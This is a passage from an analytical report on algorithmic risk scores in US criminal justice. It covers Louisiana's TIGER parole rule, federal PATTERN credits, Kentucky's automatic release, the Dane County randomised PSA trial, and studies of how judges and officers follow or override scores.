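Alexander said officials had told him that nothing he did could change his score. According to ProPublica, the factors in the score include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Alexander had violated an earlier parole, connected with a 1994 conviction for drug possession, by drinking and staying out after curfew, and this still weighed heavily in his rating three decades later.

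ProPublica found that the score does not reflect what people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves, but it also linked the moderate rating of another prisoner, Alonzo Allen, partly to write-ups for contraband, which included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. If that is accurate, bad behaviour in prison can raise the score even though good behaviour can't lower it. ACLU's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, a project based on public records requests, describes TIGER as a group of several models, one of them called the "Dynamic Risk Model". It is unclear which model produces the rating used for parole. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how the state uses the tool.

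LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the older tool. The developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people who had left Louisiana's prisons. But the figure comes from a publicity article that doesn't explain how they measured accuracy. By LSU's count, 42% of people return to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody will return would be right 58% of the time. A committee would also need to know how many people with a moderate rating reoffend, since the law newly excludes that group, and an overall accuracy rate doesn't show this.

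A rule based on predicted reoffending may also favour an ageing prisoner convicted of murder over a man like Alexander, who sold drugs and kept returning to prison. LSU reports that among the past releases in the data, none of the people convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison. Such people have usually served decades, and officials chose which ones to release, so the figure doesn't mean that murderers in general are harmless. Governor Jeff Landry promoted the 2024 changes as protection against violent criminals, so the law's supporters may not have expected this result.

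### How a tool for helping people became a bar to release

The 2024 law denies parole to the people TIGER was originally meant to identify for help. The Bureau of Justice Assistance funded a project to test the tool as part of a re-entry process for people at medium to high risk of reoffending. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that the plan was to give the people at highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training.

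Before the law changed, a low score could also help a prisoner get released, and law students at LSU used TIGER scores to argue for their clients' release. The low-risk condition is older than the 2024 law. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 5*, the bill that became that law, shows the condition as existing text with a new letter. It was probably one of the benchmarks that had allowed the committee to release some people by a majority vote instead of a unanimous one. If so, legislators turned a condition that made release easier for low-risk prisoners into one that makes release impossible for everyone else.

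Releases have since fallen steeply. In January 2026, ProPublica compared Landry's two years in office with the two years before them.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

If the committee had kept granting parole at the earlier rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. By that estimate, the drop in hearings explains about 515 of the 673 lost releases, and a stricter committee explains the other 158.

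The score explains only part of the drop in hearings. Landry took office nearly seven months before the rule began, and the new law also lengthened the good behaviour requirement from one year to three. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, adds that a 2017 law had made many more people eligible and that this group has since run out. But the count of 70 cancelled hearings understates the score's effect, because it leaves out people for whom the board never scheduled a hearing.

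The legislature has kept the low-risk condition, and in May 2026 ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* still described the algorithm as holding much of the board's power. The condition mostly affects people already in prison, because the Louisiana Legislature's *Parole ineligibility* (2024) ended parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed from August 2024 onwards.

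The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) makes an exception for some prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport. They can seek parole if the governor and the local district attorney approve a hearing. The bill lists no risk score among the conditions and overrides any law to the contrary, so a moderate rating apparently doesn't rule out parole for them. Officials still can't disregard the score for prisoners who would stay in the country.

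The rule may also be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the fact, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score the prisoner can't lower appears to do that. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

### Federal time credits

The First Step Act, which Congress passed in 2018, uses risk levels mainly to decide who benefits from taking part in prison programmes. *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022) describes how government researchers built the instrument, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The paper used records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, combines static and dynamic factors, and sorts people into four levels: minimum, low, medium and high.

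Under the Act, prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes and activities. They earn 15 if they are at minimum or low risk and their level has not risen over two assessments. Karen Doyle, an invented prisoner, spends 720 days in them. At medium risk, she earns 240 days of credit, but at the higher rate she would earn 360. People convicted of certain offences can't use the scheme.

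Doyle's risk level also affects whether she can use her credits. If it was minimum or low at her last two assessments, she can move early to a halfway house or home confinement. If it was minimum or low at her latest assessment, she can start supervised release up to a year early. At medium or high risk, she keeps the credits but can't use them unless her level falls or the warden makes an exception.

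A warden can approve a petition from Doyle if she would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower her risk, and is unlikely to reoffend. The last requirement is demanding because the warden must conclude this about someone PATTERN has rated medium or high risk. Approval can get Doyle into a halfway house or home confinement, but early supervised release still requires a low enough risk level. The Act gives the warden no power to refuse an otherwise eligible low-risk prisoner because he distrusts her.

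Staff first calculated PATTERN scores by hand, and the Bureau of Prisons later moved the work into software. Mistakes have serious consequences because so much depends on the risk level. In January 2022, after a Justice Department review, NPR reported that about 14,000 people had been put in the wrong risk category. The review also found that the tool overestimated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Software doesn't prevent all mistakes, and an error in the formula or code affects every prisoner it scores.

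### Automatic release in Kentucky

Kentucky applies a binding rule soon after arrest. Its courts let pretrial officers release people charged with certain minor, non-violent offences if their risk scores are low enough. Those released pay no money bail and don't have to wait for a judge. Anyone who doesn't qualify goes before a judge, who receives the score as advice.

In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, the economist Alex Albright used the programme's introduction to estimate what would have happened to the same kinds of defendant without it. Comparing people released automatically with people who saw a judge would be misleading, because the programme selects easier cases. Under the programme, the use of money bail fell sharply and more people were released before trial. Missed court dates rose somewhat, but there was no clear increase in new arrests.

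Some of the people released automatically would otherwise have paid bail to get out. Automatic release let them keep their money and perhaps avoid a night or two in jail. The extra missed court dates harm defendants as well as the courts, since a missed date can lead to a warrant and another arrest. A county may be able to reduce missed dates with reminders and practical help, without going back to money bail.

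### What do binding scores gain and lose?

The best argument for a binding score is that officials often disagree when given the same facts. Louisiana assigns parole committee members to cases at random, yet two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the committee's chair did so nearly twice as often. A prisoner's chance of release therefore depends partly on who is on the panel. A rule tied to a score gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded facts, and an official who dislikes a prisoner's race or manner can't change it.

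Louisiana's law provides little of this benefit because a score can require the committee to refuse release but not to grant it, so low-risk prisoners still depend on which panel they get. In August 2025, four of five members voted to release Ray Soileau. His mother, whom he had assaulted, and the police department that arrested him both supported him. The fifth member's no vote was enough to keep him in prison, and he must wait five years to apply again. The federal and Kentucky rules protect low-risk people from such bad luck, since a good enough score leads to a better outcome whoever is on duty.

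A score that treats recorded facts equally can still be biased. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that counting past employment penalises people from poor areas, where jobs are scarcer. She added that counting drug convictions penalises Black people, since convictions depend partly on where police patrol. A biased factor in a binding score harms everyone it applies to, not just the people who come before one biased official, and nobody can correct for it.

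Supporters also value predictability and speed. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the Louisiana bill, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out the most deserving prisoners. The number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which weakens his argument, although that figure doesn't show how many people were waiting. The new law's effects were also hard to predict. In *Our Perspective on Louisiana’s 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024), the Parole Project, a group that helps people leaving prison, told prisoners who were then eligible for parole that their eligibility would not change, but some of them later had their hearings cancelled.

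A score can show that 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend but not which 40. Critics often object to this, but a parole board doesn't know which 40 either. Their better argument is that a board can hear facts that the formula leaves out. In 2021, Alonzo Allen came before the Louisiana committee with the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. One member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. The warden described how hard Allen had worked on his addiction, including in classes that could no longer shorten his sentence. The panel voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was driving a truck full time and had not broken the terms of his parole.

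Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend, and reporters may have chosen his case because it turned out well. But the committee's record gives little support to the claim that it was releasing people carelessly. Over five years, 22.2% of the people it paroled reoffended, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. Some of that gap exists because the committee picked safer people, as it was supposed to do.

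If a prisoner such as Alexander cannot change his score, parole also no longer gives him a reason to finish a course or stay out of fights. Federal prisoners have more to gain from programmes, because those that earn credits can also help to lower their PATTERN scores.

### Does it matter whether a rule grants or denies liberty?

The invented county from the start of the report scored 1,000 defendants and rated 400 low risk and 600 higher. Applying each kind of rule to these same scores shows how the rules differ.

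| Rule | People rated low | People rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Only grants release, as in Kentucky | The county releases all 400, and police arrest 40 of them again | A judge hears all 600 cases |
| Only denies release, as in Louisiana | An official hears all 400 cases | The county holds all 600, including 440 who would not have been arrested again |
| Does both | The county releases all 400 | The county holds all 600 |

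The federal scheme comes closest to both granting and denying release by score, but it is less strict because the warden can approve petitions. When a rule that only grants release is wrong, the courts and future victims are harmed, which is why Kentucky limits its rule to minor charges. A rule that only denies release errs by detaining people who would have done no harm and who have no one to appeal to.

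Kentucky can count the missed court dates that follow automatic release and tighten its rule if there are too many. Louisiana may never learn whether its rule is too strict, because it can't observe how the people it holds would have behaved if released.

A rule that only grants liberty can still be unfair. If poverty raises people's scores, richer defendants will get more of the automatic releases. A judge may also come to treat failing to qualify as a sign of danger, even though it was never meant to be one.

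Whether a rule grants or denies liberty also depends on what the person had before. Louisiana mostly has no parole for people who commit offences now, so offering it to the low-risk among them would be a grant. For Alexander, who already had a hearing date, the same rule was a denial. A more useful test is whether a person with an unfavourable score can still argue his case to someone with the power to release him. In Kentucky that someone is a judge. In federal prisons it is a warden, though the right to petition helps little if wardens rarely agree. European law reflects a similar concern when it restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

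## How do judges respond when they are given a score?

Binding rules like Louisiana's are rare. In most courts the judge sees the score and then decides, so the score can improve decisions only if it leads the judge to change the right ones. Some critics fear that judges will defer to the score and stop examining the case. Others fear that judges will ignore it, or follow it for some defendants and not others.

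### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of the first randomised field trial of an algorithmic risk score in a criminal court (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). At a person's first appearance, the judge chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the person has to deposit to be released. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but they gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases into one group.

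If Adam Reed, the invented burglary defendant, had come before this court, the last digit of his case number would have determined whether the judge saw his scores. Either way, the judge would have had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Reed's lawyer might have described his job, his family and his time in the county, and the prosecutor might have added details about his record. The study therefore tested what the PSA adds to the information a judge already has.

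Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, with one case per person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation, and the percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
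|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the recommendation was a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. But according to the trial's counts, the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time *without* seeing it. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, presumably because the judge and the formula both rely on the criminal record. Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

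The PSA seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. Even when shown the PSA results, the judge gave a signature bond to nearly half of the people recommended for cash bail.

Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes, overall or within groups defined by race or sex. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the PSA affected decisions about women and men differently. In their data, the judge imposed cash bail on 20.9% of women without the PSA and 16.2% with it, while the rate for men rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. The PSA doesn't use sex as a factor, so any such difference would have to come from other parts of women's records or from how the judge read their scores. The study found no substantial effect on racial differences.

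### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The selective labels problem applies here too, since nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The trial can therefore show whether providing the PSA raised or lowered the number of the judge's false positives, but not how many there were.

The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works for new arrests.

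| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (false negative) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail (behaviour on a signature bond unknown) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The case number determined which group each person was in, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would avoid arrest on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70%. Without the PSA, 52.4% of the group got a signature bond and avoided arrest, so the other 17.6% must have got cash bail, and they are the false positives. With the PSA, 53.1% got a signature bond and avoided arrest, which leaves 16.9% as false positives. If the true share is 65%, the false positives are 12.6% without the PSA and 11.9% with it. The assumed share changes both figures but not the difference between them, which is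 0.7 percentage points.

False negatives also fell, by 1.1 points, so by this simple calculation the judge's error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the PSA. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus seven points, so the result is indistinguishable from no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant change. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely, but it can't exclude one of a few points, which would still matter in a court with thousands of cases a year.

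The method relies on two assumptions that the judge could have broken. One is that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told Reed that he had a high score for missing court, Reed might make more effort to turn up, whatever the bail decision. The other is that a decision doesn't depend on whether earlier cases came with a printout. But the same judge decided cases in both groups, and could have learned from the printouts which facts earn points and applied this to everyone. That would hide part of the PSA's effect. The researchers tried to limit this problem by using only each person's first case, and they found no sign of it when they checked.

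The definition of a mistake is also narrow. Cash bail counts as correct if the person would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if they would have paid the bail and offended anyway. Imai and colleagues separate people who would offend only if given a signature bond from those who would offend either way, but this requires stronger assumptions.

### Would the PSA have done better alone?

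No one in the trial let the PSA decide a case, but its recommendation is known for every case, so a partial comparison is possible. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the idea with an example from lending. If a loan officer approves a loan that software would have refused, the lender finds out whether the borrower repays, but it can't find this out if the officer refuses a loan that the software would have approved.

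In the Dane County cases without a printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommendation was cash bail. Following the recommendation would have added a false positive for each of the 195 who had no new arrest. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the recommendation was a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved, but giving them signature bonds could have removed at most 89 false positives. So if more than 89 of the 195 had no new arrest, following the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did.

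Best-case and worst-case reasoning of this kind gives a range instead of a single number. D'Amour shows that combining the cases with and without the PSA gives a narrower range than either set alone.

This is how Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the result mentioned earlier, that always following the recommendation would have meant more unnecessary cash bail (false positives) without significantly changing the number of false negatives. The increase in false positives was clearest among men and non-white defendants.

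The result for total mistakes is weaker. Always following the PSA would have produced significantly more mistakes about new arrests for non-white defendants, but the difference was not clear for defendants overall. The judge's decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations if one unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not show the PSA to be better at any of them.

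Some of the harshness may come from the county's policy rather than the scores. The recommendation came from a local matrix that combined the three scores with considerations such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it would tolerate. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research now advises courts to leave money bail out of the matrix. If Dane County had reserved cash bail for higher scores, the same PSA would have produced fewer false positives. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the county's threshold than against the PSA's ability to rank defendants.

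Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which a judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found would provide it only for people with a flag for violence and fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. That rule would reduce mistakes by only about one percentage point. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge. However, they gave it only the PSA's facts and a short instruction, and a model trained on what earlier defendants did might perform differently.

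The trial covers one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these interim results as an illustration of their method, not the final analysis. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still rely on the trial as the only randomised field trial of how judges use a risk score. Most other evidence from real courts comes from comparing decisions before and after a policy change.

### Kentucky's judges returned to their habits

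A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. It also made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from that default. The score therefore had more force than the Dane County printout, but less than it had in the automatic release programme described earlier.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges substantially changed how they set bail after the Kentucky law took effect, but the number of people released rose only a little. That increase faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased. A study of only the first few months would have given a misleading impression of the reform.

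Alex Albright studied the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). She found that judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more. Both patterns can widen a racial gap even if the formula gives the same score to people with the same record.

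The wider evidence on race is less clear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles. It found little evidence that risk assessment affects racial and ethnic groups differently, but also few high-quality studies. An average across many courts could also hide a pattern like Kentucky's.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Besides simulating full compliance with Virginia's sentencing instrument, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it after its introduction in 2003. Judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

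Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises their scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. A Virginia judge who gave a 20-year-old a lighter sentence than his score suggested might still have agreed with the prediction. In that case, better training in how to read scores wouldn't change the decision, because the judge was also considering blame, which the score doesn't measure.

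Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marriage and employment were also associated with more lenient departures from the instrument's advice, whereas Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice implied. A judge could defend leniency towards someone with a job by arguing that prison would end their employment. The racial difference is much harder to defend and suggests bias, although judges may also have known things about the cases that the researchers didn't.

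### Which judges improve on the score?

A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may be using information that the algorithm lacks, or may be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to separate the two by studying 62 bail judges in a jurisdiction that assigned cases to judges at random. They reported in a 2023 working paper that when judges overrode the algorithm, about 90% of them got worse results than it would have achieved, and the other 10% got better results.

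They then collected facts from case reports that the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful judges. The successful judges therefore seem to have used the extra information more systematically.

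Successful judges were significantly less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Judges evidently needed to know which extra facts mattered, as well as have access to them. The evidence is tentative because only about six of the 62 judges (10%) were successful.

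These findings don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the judge made fewer false positives than the PSA would have, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang look at misconduct among people whom judges released, while the Dane County result is mainly about unnecessary cash bail. Courts also differ in their judges and in how they turn scores into recommendations, so neither study can show that judges in general are better or worse than a formula.

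Judges vary a good deal even without a score. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases had matching outcomes 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. To follow the same score, some of the 21 would have to change their practice far more than others.

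Manchanda and colleagues also looked for decisions that didn't match any simple formula fitted to the same magistrate's other decisions. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the records for a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges outside the county, or a detail that came up at the hearing. By departing from a formula, a judge can therefore account for facts that the data got wrong or left out, as Reed's judge could after learning that he had missed court because he was in hospital. The study didn't test whether the magistrates' decisions in these cases turned out well.

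### What experiments and pooled studies add

Experiments with members of the public can show how people use advice when everyone has the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Green and Chen (2019), in which some participants saw an algorithm's prediction before making their own. Those participants predicted more accurately than people without the advice, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

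The advice in that experiment reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the defendants were high risk. In another experiment (Grgić-Hlača et al., 2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing advice. Both results suggest that people give advice limited weight. However, participants were not responsible for a real defendant, and a judge might be more cautious about following or rejecting a score.

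A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of agencies introducing risk assessment instruments. The instruments were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If 40 in 100 people would have been incarcerated without an instrument, the first ratio implies about 30 with one. If 30 in 100 would have reoffended, the second implies about 27.

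Ten fewer people in jail out of every 100 would be a substantial change, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The bigger problem is that the instruments may not have caused them. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. An agency that introduces an instrument may also be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways, such as through more treatment places or a new bail policy. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of those changes could be mistaken for effects of the instrument.

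### Do judges defer to the score or ignore it?

There is little courtroom evidence that judges defer to scores. Dane County's judge often rejected the PSA's recommendation, and in Kentucky and Virginia the influence of risk assessment faded over time. Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove deference, since the Dane County judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge hadn't seen it.

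When the Dane County judge saw the PSA, the judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and only 11% of those for a signature bond. If judges followed high scores to protect themselves from blame, that would predict the opposite pattern, because everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can identify a particular defendant who didn't need cash bail. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of mistake can also fall on different people. In lending, the lender bears the visible loss from a default, while the applicant bears the invisible harm of a wrong refusal.

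Even if judges defer little to scores on average, a wrong score can still do harm. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony, with help from an AI system that was sometimes mistaken. When the system was wrong, people who saw its answer before judging were less accurate than people who judged first. Seeing the answer first gave no reliable advantage when the system was right. Courts could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score, although this would take longer and a judge might then be reluctant to change that decision.

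There is more evidence that judges ignore scores or use them selectively. Whether that is harmful depends on the reason. Dane County's judge avoided unnecessary cash bail by rejecting recommendations, and Virginia's judges had a recognised reason to be lenient with young people. But most of the 62 bail judges seem to have made predictions worse by overriding the algorithm, and the racial differences in Kentucky and Virginia suggest that discretion can itself add unfairness.

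These findings may not apply to a prison or probation office. A judge hears from lawyers on both sides and can usually depart from a score without anyone's permission. An official with hundreds of files may have only the score and a short summary, and may need a manager's approval to override the score, as in Georgia's prisons. Some courts are busy too. Harris County holds tens of thousands of bail hearings a year, but the magistrate still hears from a prosecutor and a public defender.

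An agency could find out how its own staff respond by copying Dane County's design and withholding the score in a random half of cases. If staff matched the score 70% of the time without seeing it and 98% of the time when they saw it, the agency would know that the score was changing many of their decisions. To learn whether those decisions had improved, it would also have to track what happened to the people concerned.

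## Do professionals improve a score when they may change it?

A judge who disagrees with a score can decide against it without changing it. Many probation, prison and police officers can change the risk level itself, and later officials may see only the changed level.

Paul Meehl, who began the debate over clinical and statistical prediction, also gave the classic argument for letting professionals override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, because anyone can verify a broken leg and it almost rules out the trip by itself. The formula leaves out broken legs only because too few professors in the data had one.

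Few facts about offenders are this decisive. If Adam Reed, the invented burglary defendant, really has threatened a witness, that may be nearly as decisive. A drinking problem is far less decisive because it is common and hard to measure, and many instruments already include it.

### When does an override help?

The invented county from the start of the report flags 300 of its 1,000 defendants as high risk. Of those 300, 100 are arrested again, as are 100 of the 700 it does not flag. The table shows what happens if officers raise some of those 700 to "high". With only two risk levels, the AUC is the average of the share of people with a new arrest who were flagged and the share of people without a new arrest who were not flagged.

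| Whom the officers raise | How many have a new arrest | Correct predictions in 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 700 | 0.625 |
| 70 people, for reasons unrelated to reoffending | 10 | 650 | 0.613 |
| 70 people, for moderately useful reasons | 21 | 672 | 0.647 |
| 5 people, for "broken leg" reasons | 4 | 703 | 0.634 |

In the second row, the officers' choices are no better than random. One in seven unflagged people has a new arrest, so the county gains 10 correct predictions and loses 60. In the third row, the officers choose better than random, because the people they raise are twice as likely as other unflagged people to have a new arrest. This improves the ranking, but the county makes more mistakes in total because 49 of the 70 have no new arrest. The total would fall only if more than half of the people they raise had a new arrest.

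An agency may consider a missed reoffender five times as bad as a needless flag. Raising a person's risk level is then worthwhile if their chance of a new arrest is above one in six. Random overrides still fall below that threshold. A county with those priorities would do better to flag everyone in its moderate band, where the chance is one in five.

### What happened when officers changed scores?

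Officers override scores too often for every override to rest on a rare, decisive fact such as a broken leg. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied the LS/CMI, an interview-based instrument that probation officers use, in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*. Their Canadian sample included 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Officers changed the risk level for 35.1% of the first group and 15.1% of the second, and about nine in ten changes were upward. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the changed levels predicted every measure of reoffending less accurately than the original levels did.

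Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) found much the same with Ontario's version of the instrument in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario*, which used records on 40,539 people. Officers had changed 15.4% of the risk levels, 94.1% of them upward, and the changed levels generally predicted less well.

Prediction also suffered where officers mostly lowered the risk level, so raising levels out of caution can't be the whole problem. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, examined 3,646 people in Canada who were on probation or had left custody. Officers changed only 237 levels (6.5%), lowering 144 of them. Among those 237 people, the AUC still fell. The loss of accuracy is not always large. In a 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, officers changed 7% of levels, and the loss was not statistically significant.

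The largest study, by Cohen and colleagues, covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Supervising officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which turns 15 factors into a score from 0 to 18 and then into one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of the changes were upward. Some changes followed a written policy that allowed officers to raise the level for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were discretionary. The outcome was any new arrest within two years.

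| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy (violence, severe mental illness, youth with a long record) | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

These AUCs cover only people whose level changed. Officers left 89% of levels unchanged, so the loss of accuracy across the whole system was probably much smaller. The first row is also weak evidence about officers' judgement of individuals, because they put 93% of that group in the highest level and so barely distinguished between people.

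Discretionary overrides are a better test of judgement. The next table sorts the same 13,228 people in two ways.

| Level | New arrest, by original level | New arrest, by changed level | People originally at this level | People at this level after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
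| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

Before the changes, people at moderate risk were about four times as likely to be arrested again as people at low risk. Afterwards, even people in the highest level had a lower arrest rate than the original moderate group.

Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the total arrest rate is 15.0% whether people are grouped by their original or their overridden risk levels. But both groupings contain the same people, so the totals would match whatever effect supervision had.

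An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments provides better evidence. It found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. The simplest explanation is that the officers' reasons added nothing to the prediction. Officers may instead have picked out riskier people, with supervision then cancelling the difference.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the instruments. Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA, and Wormith received royalties from the LS/CMI. Their results are in the same direction as Guay and Parent's, but an agency considering a new override rule would do well to have outsiders test it.

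### Why do officers mostly raise the level?

Part of the explanation could be that people at the bottom of a scale can only move up. Nearly half of the federal overrides involved people whom the PCRA had rated low risk. But officers could have moved people at moderate risk in either direction, and they raised the level of 98.3% of those they moved. They lowered 33 of the roughly 22,000 people in the highest level.

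Fear of blame could explain this pattern, because people notice when someone an officer left at low risk commits a serious crime, but not when supervision was unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers consider people convicted of sex offences untreatable and want the system to "err on the side of caution". But none of these studies measured fear of blame directly, and it doesn't explain why most changes in Guay and Parent's sample were downward.

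Officers may also have doubted that a general instrument could assess people convicted of sex offences. The PCRA predicts any new arrest, whereas an officer may be thinking of one rare and very serious crime. Later research found that the PCRA predicts general and violent reoffending in this group, and that many of them have fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. Under the sex offence policy, officers raised 5,596 people who had started at low risk, moving nine in ten of them straight to the highest level. Only 6.5% of the 5,596 had a new arrest. The federal system has since told officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level.

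The severity of a possible crime can be a good reason to watch someone closely, even if the crime is unlikely. The agency could raise the level of supervision without changing the risk level. Recording the person as "high risk" would overstate the probability of the crime, and a later official may rely on that label.

Officers' written reasons suggest that they often count the same fact twice. The most common reasons for discretionary federal overrides were drug or alcohol problems (25.1%) and mental health (14.2%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as criminal history, employment and friends. Similarly, a study of the youth version of the LS/CMI, listed by the Quebec research centre CIRICS, found that officers were more likely to raise the risk level of young people who already scored badly on criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes.

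Other federal overrides had little to do with risk. Some officers raised the level because a person wore a location monitor or owed money to the court, which meant more work for the officers. An agency that needs to record workload could use a separate field for it.

Overrides can also affect groups differently. White people made up 35% of the federal sample but 54% of those whose level was changed, largely because many of the changes involved sex offences. Orton and colleagues found that the use of overrides varied with race and gender.

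### VioGén: police may only raise the level

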